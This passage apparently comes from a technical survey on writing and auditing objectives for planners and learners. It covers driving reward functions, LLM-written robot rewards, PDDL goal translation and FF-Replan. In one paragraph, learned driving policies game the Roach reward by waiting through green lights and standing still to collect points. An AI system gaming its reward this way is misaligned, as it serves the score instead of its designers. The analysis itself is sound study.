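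| Missing attributes | No term for something people care about, such as passenger comfort | a warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms for one result, such as repair costs and a collision penalty | a warning |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained system did well | a warning |
| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as what ends a trip | a warning |

The loophole check usually requires watching a trained system, while the other checks need only the written objective and an account of how its designers developed it.

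### Rewarding a way of driving

Most of the value of a drive comes at the end, when the car arrives or fails to. A learner that receives no reward until then has trouble working out which of its actions mattered, so designers add smaller rewards along the way for behaviour that usually helps, a practice called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it. Examples included rewards for overtaking or keeping a distance from other vehicles, and penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, or steering anything but straight.

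Each of these hints is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A term for a real cost can also conflict with safety, as when a fuel penalty discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. But saving fuel saves money, so a planner with the right weights is doing what its designers want when it trades one benefit against the other. Staying in the centre of the lane has no benefit in itself that could justify giving up safety.

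Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely. Eight used shaping, and none of those eight discussed such a guarantee or listed the shaping terms separately from the real objective. One of the eight, on a racing game, reported that the cars failed to take the best line partly because the shaped reward kept them in the middle of the track.

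### A crash halfway, or a parked car

To check the preference order, an auditor needs two trips that almost everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could score both trips under nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash the higher total.

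One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward function gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 points for moving fully into the other lane and 0.00002 for total damage to the car, if damage runs from 0 to 1, as the audit interprets it. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and is wrecked in the other lane at the halfway point scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points. The parked car scores 0. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, and it would have to be about 25 million times larger for the parked car to score higher.

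In other cases, a penalty that looks severe is small compared with the rest of the reward. CIRL, a 2018 system, loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, but every tenth of a second it gains points equal to its speed in km/h, so at 60 km/h it regains the 100 points in a sixth of a second. A drive that crashes halfway along a 1 km route totals 16,900 points.

One of the seven reward functions was for the racing game, where a crash hurts nobody. The other six were for simulated road driving.

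### Indifference points

The two remaining reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, but that doesn't show whether they penalised crashes enough. Real driving always carries some risk, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before staying parked would score better. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip, and let $p$ be the probability that the car arrives safely instead of crashing halfway. Driving and staying parked score equally when

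$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

which gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{idle}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

Suppose a successful trip scores +10, a crash −90 and staying parked 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score when the probability of a successful trip, $p$, is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long and the crash happens halfway, the car covers 90 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the failed one, so the *indifference point* is 95 km per collision. A car that crashes once every 100 km therefore scores better by driving than by staying parked, although no passenger would accept that risk.

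Knox and colleagues used US figures for police-reported crashes among drivers aged 16 and 17 to estimate how often such a driver would crash while legally drunk, which works out to roughly 2,000 km per collision. All nine reward functions set a looser standard. The strictest, from a 2019 system named LeTS-Drive, had an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision, about 2,000 times worse. To match the drunk teenager's rate in the example above, the score for a crash would have to fall from −90 to about −1,995.

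The other reward function that passed the preference check was for crossing intersections where the car's view is blocked. The table compares it with three of the others.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none; driving always scores higher |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | none; driving always scores higher |
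| Blocked-view intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km per collision |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km per collision |

The audit's appendix lists −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and only the second value leads to the published figure of 1.02 km.

The LeTS-Drive figure also depends on an assumption about the parked car. The reward function contains only penalties, including one for every tenth of a second, and the auditors applied that time penalty to the parked car for the full two minutes before the simulation stops. If declining a trip carried no penalty, staying parked would score 0 and beat even a perfect drive. The indifference point therefore depends on the rules for ending a trip as well as on the reward function. The auditors also had to assume speeds and route lengths for several papers. Different choices could shift the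 results but are unlikely to close a 2,000-fold gap.

### Tuning by trial and error

Researchers on eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. In each case, they had picked some terms, trained a system, looked at how it drove and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. The designers of ACAS X tuned their costs in a similar way.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how this process affects reward functions. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92 percent had used it to design their most recent reward function. They then gave 30 experts a small grid world in which an agent has to stay fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. Of the reward functions, 68 percent were overfitted, so they worked well with the chosen algorithm or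 settings but did worse than an alternative across a wider range of them. And 53 percent failed to describe the task correctly, so the policy with the highest total reward was not one the expert wanted.

Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to experts scoring each moment by how good it seemed, whereas the algorithm adds up the scores over time. An agent that has just drunk is closer to eating, so rewarding it seems natural. But if being hungry and not thirsty earns as much as being fed, the agent can do best by staying at the water and drinking forever. The same thinking may explain why CIRL's designers set a collision penalty of 100 alongside a speed reward of 60 every tenth of a second.

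Overfitting weakens one of the main benefits of a separate objective. If a reward function works only with the algorithm used to tune it, an engineer can't safely keep the objective and replace the algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested only learning algorithms, but a cost function tuned around one planner's approximations could fail with another planner for the same reason.

### Does a planner need a light crash penalty?

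Knox and colleagues say that the checks also apply to the cost functions used in planning and control, because these differ from reward functions only in sign. But they did not review any planners' cost functions, so their failure rates describe only research on reinforcement learning.

Knox and colleagues also discuss a defence of light crash penalties. With the scores of +10 and −90, driving beats staying parked only if the learner completes more than nine trips in ten. A beginner crashes too often to reach that rate, so it may learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs. They reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the learner improves.

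This problem still influences how researchers write rewards. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give a car up to 100 points for completing its route and subtract 1 for a collision, which also ends the trip. They kept the penalty small so that the learner would not be punished for starting to drive. The audit calculates that a crash halfway scores 49 and staying parked scores 0, so this reward function also fails the preference check.

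A planner's world model predicts crashes, so the need to learn by crashing doesn't justify giving a planner a light crash penalty. In the same example, if the planner can find a way to complete the trip with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, driving has a higher expected score than parking as long as a crash scores above −9,990. If it can't find a safe enough way, staying parked may be the right decision.

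A planner's computational shortcuts can still keep the car from moving. If it plans only four seconds ahead, it counts the risk of setting off but not the +10 at the end of a 10 km trip. Designers then have to add a reward for progress, which brings back the problems of reward shaping.

It may also consider too few options. The planner PDM-Closed, which won a 2023 driving competition, assumes that other road users will keep their present speed for four seconds. It compares 15 ways of following its lane at different target speeds, scores each with a hand-written formula, and carries out the best. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found that it did well in routine traffic but was too cautious elsewhere, because it can't change lanes. They built a hybrid that hands control to a learned policy whenever all 15 options score zero. With simple rule-based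 traffic, the scores out of 100 were:

| Planner | 1,000 random scenes | 1,000 highly interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 64 | 24 |
| Learned policy | 59 | 47 |
| Hybrid | 66 | 48 |

Lowering the crash penalty would not have helped PDM-Closed to change lanes.

### Ranked rules

All of these reward functions add up several terms, so their designers had to decide how many metres of progress are worth one collision. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, since governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. At that value, a trip worth $20 justifies driving as long as the chance of killing someone on the way is below about 1 in 580,000.

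*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) avoids the exchange rates. In a *rulebook*, each rule has a measure of how badly an outcome breaks it, such as how long the car exceeds the speed limit, and some rules rank above others. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule for progress, no amount of progress can compensate for a collision.

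Suppose an obstacle is in the car's lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. The rulebook's top rule is not to get stuck. Below it are two rules, staying in the lane and keeping clear of obstacles, and neither is ranked above the other. Passing the obstacle either way is better than stopping, but the rulebook doesn't determine which way is better. If a developer ranks the lane rule above the clearance rule, the car squeezes past, and with the opposite ranking it crosses the boundary. The company's planner needed a complete order, so an auditor would have to read the developers' finished version as well as the one a regulator had approved.

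A ranking can make a value judgement easy to see. In another example, the car can either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues rank collisions that are the car's fault as worse than collisions that others cause, so the car hits the object. A reader who thinks blame should matter less than injury can find that rule in the ranking and dispute it. In a weighted sum, the same judgement would depend on how several numbers combine.

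Strict ranking, however, can stop the car from driving at all. If avoiding collisions comes first and driving is any riskier than parking, driving is as good as staying parked only when $p = 1$, so the car never leaves. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that strict ranking can keep a car stationary for a negligible gain in clearance. Their learner estimates each objective separately. If two actions are within a set tolerance of each other on one objective, it uses lower-ranked objectives to choose between them. In CARLA, it completed more trips and had fewer collisions than similar learners with a single combined reward. But somebody still has to choose the tolerances, which act as exchange rates because they determine how much extra risk the car may accept to make progress.

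### Driving rewards since the audit

Researchers have automated parts of the audit. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but describes looking for every kind of unwanted behaviour by hand as impractical. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a program that searches for road situations in which a reward function leads to bad driving, so that the designer can revise it. In one such situation, the car crashed on an almost empty road with two other cars. The tests used simulated designers, so they don't show how much the program would help human designers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the preference check into a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of trips matches a person's.

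Reward shaping remains common. The reward function in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, includes a bonus for speed and a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane. Some descriptions of reward functions are also still incomplete. Sisask (2026) copied the rewards of an earlier system, Gigaflow, for *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, and found conflicting statements in the original article about the reward at stop lines.

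The best evidence for simpler rewards comes from Jaeger and colleagues, who compared their reward with Roach, an elaborate one that also gives points for matching a desired speed, position and heading. Under Roach, a car waiting at a red light earns the maximum points for speed, because the desired speed there is zero. Some learners therefore waited through the green light as well, to collect more points at the next red.

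The results depended on how many samples the learning algorithm processed before each update. With batches of 256 samples, the Roach reward led to a driving score of 34 out of 100 and the simple reward to 21. With batches of 1,024, Roach fell to 2 and the simple reward rose to 38. Under Roach, many cars had stopped driving, since a stationary car still earns points for its position and heading. Larger batches make it practical to train on far more data, and with 300 million samples the simple reward reached 64. A hand-written planner scored 73, but it had advance information about the test situations, which no real car would have.

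A simple reward isn't always better. On another benchmark, nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues raised their score from 91.3 to 93.9 by doubling the training data and adding separate terms for comfort, speed and safe distance, in the proportions the benchmark uses. They advise against this reward elsewhere, because in CARLA it encouraged cars to stand still, which worsened the results. A simple reward also doesn't ensure that a policy can handle unfamiliar traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy with rewards only for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions and road edges. In the interactive scenes, it scored 60 among copies of itself but 39 among recordings of real traffic.

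When a reward function is short, a problem in the rules around it can also be easy to miss. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated drivers 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. A driver that crashes and stops scores −0.75, worse than staying parked. But the simulation continues after a crash, so a driver that hits another car and then reaches the goal scores +0.25, better than staying parked.

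### From hand-written costs to end-to-end driving

Censi and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, wrote in 2019 that its cars searched for the path that broke the ranked rules least. They added that this description might not match the company's current or future products, so it is weak evidence of how commercial cars plan today.

In *end-to-end driving*, a neural network turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. People may still write an objective for training. *STEER* (2026) describes a network that outputs a path, sometimes after reasoning in words. When it answers without this reasoning, 90 percent of its training reward comes from a driving score and 10 percent from using the correct format. An auditor can apply the eight checks to that reward, but correcting it means retraining the network.

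Another approach gives the network its reward weights as an input. During training, each simulated driver gets random weights, and the network learns to drive differently for each set. Distelzweig and colleagues produced aggressive, normal and cautious drivers from a single network by changing ten numbers, without retraining. This restores some of the freedom to replace an objective, but only within the range of weights used in training. Sisask, for example, drew the collision weight from between 0 and 1, so using a weight of 50 would require retraining the network, as would adding a new term.

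## Reward functions written by language models for robot controllers

An online planner can switch to a new objective while it runs, unlike a network trained on a set range of reward weights. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023). They used the language model GPT-4 to turn plain English instructions into reward functions, which a planner acted on immediately. The system solved about 90 percent of 17 tasks with simulated robots.

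### From an instruction to a reward

Language models know little about the motor commands of a particular robot, but they can describe movement in words. Yu and colleagues therefore used two prompts. The first asks GPT-4 to fill in a form about the desired motion, with entries such as the height of the torso and of each foot. The second lists a few functions that set the terms of a reward, and asks GPT-4 to turn the completed form into code that calls them. The resulting reward has the form

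$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each *residual* $r_i$ is the gap between a feature of the situation and its target $\psi_i$, such as the torso's actual height minus the desired height. The norm $n_i$, which squares the gap in these experiments, turns it into a cost that is zero at the target and grows with distance. The weight $w_i$ determines how much the term counts.

One user asked a simulated four-legged robot to stand upright on its two back feet like a human. GPT-4 wrote code that set these terms:

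| Term | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 0.65 m | 1.0 |
| Torso pitch | 90° | 0.6 |
| Torso roll | 0° | 0.1 |
| Torso position | the origin | 0.3 |
| Heading | east | 0.3 |
| Height of each front foot | 0.65 m | 2.0 |
| Height of each back foot | 0 m | 2.0 |

The user then wrote that the front paws didn't need to be at a certain height and that the controller could decide. GPT-4's new code left out the two front-foot terms and kept the other targets. Under the first reward, letting both front paws hang 20 cm too low added a penalty of 2 × 2 × 0.2², or 0.16, about the same as leaning 30° away from upright. The second reward removed that penalty, so the planner could use the front legs for balance.

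The planner works online, so the new reward took effect without retraining. This matters because language models often write bad rewards. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average reward written by a language model fails in reinforcement learning, so developers need several attempts to get a good one. With an online planner, a user can see a bad reward's effects at once and ask for another.

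### How the planner searches

The planner is MuJoCo MPC, which Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Predictive Sampling*. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and MPC stands for *model predictive control*, which means planning a short sequence of actions, carrying out the first, then planning again from the new state. The simplest method in the software, also called Predictive Sampling, repeats four steps:

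1. Measure the robot's current state.
2. Make many copies of the current plan and add random noise to each.
3. Simulate the plan and all its copies as far as the horizon, and add up the costs of each.
4. Keep the one with the lowest total as the new plan.

Meanwhile, the robot carries out the action that the latest plan gives for that moment. In the examples by Howell and colleagues, each update took between 1 and 20 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues used Predictive Sampling for a robot hand and iLQG for the four-legged robot. iLQG improves a single plan by calculating how small changes to it would affect the objective's value.

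Both methods search only near the current plan and ignore everything beyond the horizon. Howell and colleagues argue that finding the best plan would be pointless, since the state would change before the search finished. The planner also doesn't weigh outcomes by probability, because the simulator predicts a single future for each plan. A risk setting changes how much large costs count but doesn't add probabilities.

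This kind of search can make a correct reward look wrong. When Yu and colleagues left out the first prompt and asked a robot to open a drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward only for the drawer being open. That was what the user wanted, but the robot failed. The term has a weight of 10, so every plan in which the hand doesn't move the drawer before the horizon gets the same penalty of 10. The reward therefore didn't favor plans that brought the hand closer to the drawer.

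With both prompts, GPT-4 added a term for the distance between the palm and the handle, with a weight of 5. This term adds 1.25 to the total at 50 cm and 0.80 at 40 cm, so even a small movement towards the handle lowers the total. An exact planner with a long enough horizon would not have needed this term. It is reward shaping, which the audit of driving rewards counted as a fault, but this planner could not open the drawer without it.

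A slow computer can also make a cost function look faulty. In tests by Howell and colleagues on slower machines, a simulated four-legged robot often struggled to climb a steep slope. Slowing the simulation gave the planner time to find a way up, with no change to the cost function.

### Results on 17 tasks

Nine of the tasks, such as sitting down, rolling over and turning to face the sunset, were for the four-legged robot. The other eight were for a simulated arm with a human-like hand, which had to move objects, turn on a faucet and open a drawer. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten reward functions and the researchers ran each one 50 times. Most tests of success used physical measurements. For example, a lifted object had to stay above 0.4 m for one second.

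The comparison system, Code as Policies, had GPT-4 call ready-made skills such as walking or closing the hand, and it solved about 50 percent of the tasks. Language to Rewards did clearly better on 11 of the 17 tasks and about as well on the rest. But Code as Policies had only three movement skills for each robot, and a larger library might have narrowed the gap.

Yu and colleagues also measured how many tasks each system could solve if it wrote several programs and kept the best. That measure assumes somebody can recognise the best program, which a user at home would have to do by watching the robot. When the reward was right, the planner succeeded almost every time on most tasks, but it was less consistent at standing on two legs and setting a banana upright.

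The researchers also tested the system on a real arm, which pushed and grasped objects. The planner tended to produce movements too fast for real hardware, so they added a term that penalised high speeds. They showed successful attempts but gave no success rate, so the trial shows only that the method can work outside a simulator.

### Who wrote the objective?

The user who asked the robot to stand up chose none of the numbers in the table. The researchers had set the weights, and GPT-4 could not change them using the functions in the prompts, except by switching a term off. The torso height of 0.65 m also came from the researchers, who stated the robot's upright height in their first prompt. GPT-4 chose which terms to use and filled in the other targets.

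GPT-4's code sets the origin as the robot's target position and east as its target heading, although the user requested neither. The function for the torso requires either a position or a speed, and either a heading or a turning rate, so GPT-4 had to supply values for them. As a result, standing one metre from the origin adds a penalty of 0.3, nearly twice the penalty for the drooping paws. The prompt also includes an instruction to use best judgement when unsure of a value, and the finished code doesn't show which numbers are guesses and which the user requested.

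The researchers had also fixed in advance the simulator, the list of objects, the available terms and a separate form for each type of robot. The system couldn't handle rewards that change over time. In a blog post also titled *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, Yu and Xia (2023) explain that language models still struggled to write a whole reward function from scratch, and that users would have to understand the code to correct it. They consider the completed form easier for users to read. But users can't tell from the form whether GPT-4 makes a mistake later, when it turns the form into code.

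Yu and colleagues did not test whether users can find a wrong term by reading the code, but their examples suggest that this would often be hard. In one, after the robot stood up, the user asked for a moonwalk, in which the robot moves backwards while its feet swing as if it were walking forwards. GPT-4 set the swing of the back feet to −0.2, which made them swing backwards too. The user explained what a moonwalk is and asked for a speed of 0.5 m/s, and GPT-4 changed the swing to +0.2. The mistake was one minus sign, in the sixth of seven values passed to a function, and it is much easier to see in the robot's movement than in the code.

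Missing terms are harder to notice, whether the user reads the code or watches the robot. In another example, a user had the robot put an apple in an open drawer, then told it to release the apple and move its hand away. GPT-4 reset the reward and wrote one new term, for moving the palm to its resting position. The new code had no term for the apple or the drawer, so the reward didn't favor leaving the apple inside or keeping the drawer open. Nothing in the published example suggests that this caused trouble, but a user who only watched the robot would notice the omission only if it did.

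### More freedom for the language model

Later systems let the language model write more of the objective. In *CoRAL* (2026), Cicek, Er and Oguz have a language model write cost functions for a robot arm, including the weights and any terms it can build from the available measurements. A sampling planner uses these costs to choose movements ten times a second. If the robot keeps failing, the language model receives a record of the attempts and can revise the cost function, the estimated mass and friction of the objects, or both. On unfamiliar tasks that depend on contact and force, Cicek and colleagues report success rates more than 50 percent higher on average than those of earlier systems.

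Changes to the objective are harder to interpret when the same language model can repair both the world model and the cost function. Suppose an object barely moves when the robot pushes it, because it is heavier than the world model assumes. The language model could raise the estimated mass, which would correct the error, or lower the cost of effort so that the robot pushes harder. Either might work on that object, but lowering the cost of effort would distort the cost function and leave the wrong mass in the world model. The system also stores successful cost functions for reuse, so the distortion could carry over to similar tasks. The tuned costs of ACAS X carry a similar risk, although engineers decided what to change in that system.

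Designers of driving systems have been more restrictive. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) lets a language model adjust a given list of cost weights and limits, but not add new ones. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model adjusts a planner's cost function when a passenger makes a request or the traffic situation changes, but it can't alter the very large penalty for exceeding a set risk of collision. An auditor can check that penalty once and rely on it even when the language model changes other terms.

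### Goals that pass every check

A robot's user can watch the result, but other planners return a list of steps, which may look sensible even if the goal is wrong. Many of these planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which uses two files. The *domain file* describes the possible actions, and the *problem file* gives the objects, the starting situation, the goal and sometimes a quantity to minimise, called the *metric*.

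*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in such files. The researchers gave language models a correct domain file and a description in English, and asked for the problem file. Software checked that the file was valid and that a planner could solve it, and another language model, the *critic*, compared it with the description. If a file failed, the first model had up to two chances to repair it. The researchers then compared the result with a reference file that the models had never seen.

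In the results below, the models had no worked example to follow. The simpler problems come from the Planetarium benchmark. The harder ones involve time or numerical quantities, and all of them have a metric.

| Model and problems | Passed every check | Same meaning as reference | Same structure as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, simpler | 100% | 93% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, simpler | 100% | 100% | 77% |
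| GPT-5.5, harder | 98% | not measured | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, harder | 93% | not measured | 25% |

On the simpler problems, all 59 of GPT-5.5's files passed every check, but four described a different task from the reference. The planner would have solved the wrong problem, and nothing would have alerted the user. Opus 4.7's files for the simpler problems all had the right meaning, even though nearly a quarter differed in structure from the reference. The low figures for the harder problems therefore don't measure how many files were wrong. However, Rosa and colleagues found missing and incorrect metrics in some of the files for the harder problems, so some planners would have minimised the wrong quantity or none at all.

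The critic was a weak safeguard in the main experiments, which used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers judged 24 files by hand, and the critic's verdicts matched theirs on 13. It accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful files and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones.

In figures from the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), more than 96 percent of the files that earlier models wrote on Planetarium had valid syntax, but only 25 to 34 percent had the right meaning. Newer models have improved quickly. Even with better models, the survey points out, a new task has no reference file, so the only formal statement of what the user wants is the one that needs checking.

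Sometimes the planner's language can't express what a user wants. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from staff at their company, which uses planners to test video games. Half of the goals couldn't be expressed with the given actions and objects, and the correct response to those was to say so. Six models from 2025 each handled 92 to 96 percent of the goals correctly. In 18 of their 33 errors, the model wrote a goal for a request that the planner couldn't represent. The user would then get a plan for something they hadn't asked for, instead of a more useful error message.

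### Whole POMDP models

Language models can write the world model as well as the objective. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents POMDP Coder. A language model uses ten human demonstrations to write four short programs, for the starting state, the effects of actions, the observations and the reward. A separate solver then plans with these programs. In every simulated test, the system matched or beat the alternatives, including one in which a language model chose each action directly.

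The programs are short enough to read, but the test that selects them only counts how many recorded events a program gives a nonzero probability, however small. In the Tiger problem, a program that set the accuracy of listening at 0.5 would score as well as one with the correct 0.85, even though listening would then give no information. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours overly broad predictions.

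When the system learned only from the demonstrations, its agent sometimes walked into lava because the world model didn't include the fact that lava is deadly. An observer might mistake this flaw in the world model for a reward that lacked a penalty for dying.

The solver also has preferences of its own. To each step's cost it adds

$$-\hat r - \lambda \log \hat p + \alpha \hat h$$

where $\hat r$ is the expected reward, $\hat p$ is the probability of the observation that the plan relies on, and $\hat h$ measures how uncertain the resulting belief is. The settings $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ make the planner avoid plans that depend on unlikely observations and favour plans that gather information. Only the first term comes from the reward program, so the planner isn't maximising expected reward alone, and an auditor who read only that program would miss the rest.

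POMDP Coder needs the true states after each episode, which are often impossible to get outside a simulator. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*. Their system, Pinductor, scores each candidate model by how well it predicts what the agent observed, and it performed about as well as POMDP Coder despite having less information. In most of their tests, however, the score doesn't include the reward, so a candidate with the wrong objective can score as well as one with the right objective if both predict the same observations. When the reward program is wrong, Pinductor does give the language model examples of the mismatch to use in revising the code.

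## FF-Replan: a competition winner that ignored probabilities

The solver in POMDP Coder adds its own preferences to the objective, whereas FF-Replan leaves most of the objective out. It removes every probability from a problem before solving it, yet in 2004 it won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, where most entries used MDP methods. In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) ran a revised version on the problems from the 2006 competition. It was not an official entry, but it did better overall than the winner. They called it a baseline and hoped other planners would soon beat it.

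### Two ways to remove chance

The 2004 organisers extended the planning language PDDL with probabilities and rewards to create PPDDL. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes the rules. A server sent the planner the current state, the planner replied with an action, and the server drew the outcome at random. Each planner had 15 minutes to attempt a problem 30 times. In problems with rewards, the score for an attempt was the value of the goal, if the planner reached it, minus the cost of the actions.

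In PPDDL, an action that reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck could look like this:

```
(:action short-route
  :precondition (at-start)
  :effect (and (not (at-start))
               (decrease (reward) 1)
               (probabilistic 0.9 (at-goal)
                              0.1 (stuck))))
```

The action's definition contains both the step's cost and the probabilities, while a separate problem file contains the goal and its value. Anyone auditing the whole objective therefore has to read the world model too.

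FF-Replan rewrites each probabilistic action so that its result is certain, a step called *determinisation*. It then gives the problem to FF, a fast classical planner. Classical planners assume that every action has one known result. FF looks for a short plan and ignores the rewards. FF-Replan follows the plan until something unexpected happens, then runs FF again from the new state.

The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action, so the short route always reached the goal in its model. The later version turns every outcome into a separate action. FF can then choose between a short route that reaches the goal and one that gets stuck, as if the agent could choose the outcome. When FF picks the successful one, FF-Replan carries out the real action, which still fails one time in ten.

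### A penalty with no effect

Suppose there is also a safe route that takes two steps and always reaches the goal. Each step subtracts 1 from the utility, reaching the goal adds 100, and getting stuck is permanent. The short route has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 1, or 89, and the safe route has 100 − 2, or 98. An exact planner therefore takes the safe route, but both versions of FF-Replan take the short one because it appears to reach the goal in one step.

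Now add a penalty $D$ for getting stuck. The expected utility of the short route becomes $89 - 0.1D$:

| Penalty for getting stuck | Short route | Safe route | Exact planner | FF-Replan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 98 | safe | short |
| 1,000 | −11 | 98 | safe | short |
| 100,000 | −9,911 | 98 | safe | short |

FF-Replan takes the short route whatever values for the penalty $D$ and the goal $G$ are in the file. The safe route is better whenever $G + D$ is more than 10, but FF-Replan always behaves as if this sum were worth less than ten steps. An engineer could make it take the safe route only by changing the goal or removing the short route from the world model.

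In the Tiger problem, a short-sighted planner still became more cautious when the penalty rose. Here the penalty has no effect, and an auditor could not tell that from the file.

### Results by domain

Fourteen of the 20 problems in 2004 came from two families in which the agent can recover from any mistake. In Blocksworld, the agent stacks blocks and drops them a quarter of the time. In Boxworld, it delivers boxes with trucks that end up in the wrong city a fifth of the time. The winning version solved 12 of these 14 problems on every attempt and never solved the other two, apparently because FF took too long. The all-outcomes version, which Yoon and colleagues tested afterwards, solved all 14 every time.

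The table gives the number of successful attempts out of 30 on the other six problems. The last column is the number that the best possible policy would average.

| Problem | Likeliest outcome | All outcomes | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno Travel | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Fileworld | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Tireworld, with roadside help | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tireworld, without help | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 0 | 11 | 19 |
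| Exploding Blocksworld | 3 | 5 | 15 |

Keeping only the most likely outcome fails in Zeno Travel. Finishing an action, such as boarding a plane, succeeds only once in 20 or more tries, so the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. In the simplified problem nobody can ever board, so FF finds no plan. The all-outcomes version repeats the action until it works.

In Tireworld without help, a car gets a flat tyre on 15 percent of its moves and is stranded if it has no spare. The best policy makes detours to collect spares and succeeds 57 percent of the time. FF plans as if flats never happen, so it takes the direct route without collecting spares. That route takes nine moves, which gives a success rate of 0.85⁹, or about 23 percent. Both versions of FF-Replan succeeded 7 times in 30, also about 23 percent.

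In Towers of Hanoise, the planner moves disks between pegs, and every move risks losing a disk. Moving two disks at once saves steps but is riskier until the largest disk is in place. A planner that always moves two disks when it can should succeed 37 percent of the time, and the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts. In Exploding Blocksworld, putting down a block can destroy whatever is underneath. FF-Replan did badly, but every other entrant failed on all 30 attempts, including those that reasoned about the probabilities.

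FF-Replan's victory depended heavily on the choice of problems. When Younes and colleagues left out Blocksworld and Boxworld, FF-Replan fell behind four other planners, although the top one had benefited from a server fault. They concluded that adding random failures to an ordinary planning problem isn't enough to test planning under uncertainty.

The 2006 competition had nine domains with 15 problems each. The official winner, FPG, learned its policy by reinforcement learning. The success rates, in percent, were:

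| Domain | Dead ends | FF-Replan, all outcomes | FF-Replan, likeliest outcome | FPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | no | 86 | 77 | 63 |
| Elevators | no | 93 | 93 | 76 |
| Random | no | 100 | 73 | 65 |
| Zeno World | no | 100 | 7 | 27 |
| Drive | yes | 71 | 0 | 56 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | yes | 52 | 52 | 43 |
| Pitchcatch | yes | 54 | 0 | 23 |
| Schedule | yes | 51 | 0 | 54 |
| Tireworld | yes | 82 | 69 | 75 |
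| Average | | 77 | 41 | 54 |

The version that won in 2004 would have averaged less than FPG. The all-outcomes version had the highest success rate in five domains and the second highest in the other four. It did surprisingly well in some domains with dead ends, which Yoon and colleagues attribute mainly to FF's speed on large problems. They also found that the new Exploding Blocksworld problems were much easier than the old one, and that many Tireworld problems didn't require a careful route. On some that did, FF-Replan was lucky and got no flat tyres.

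### When replanning is good enough

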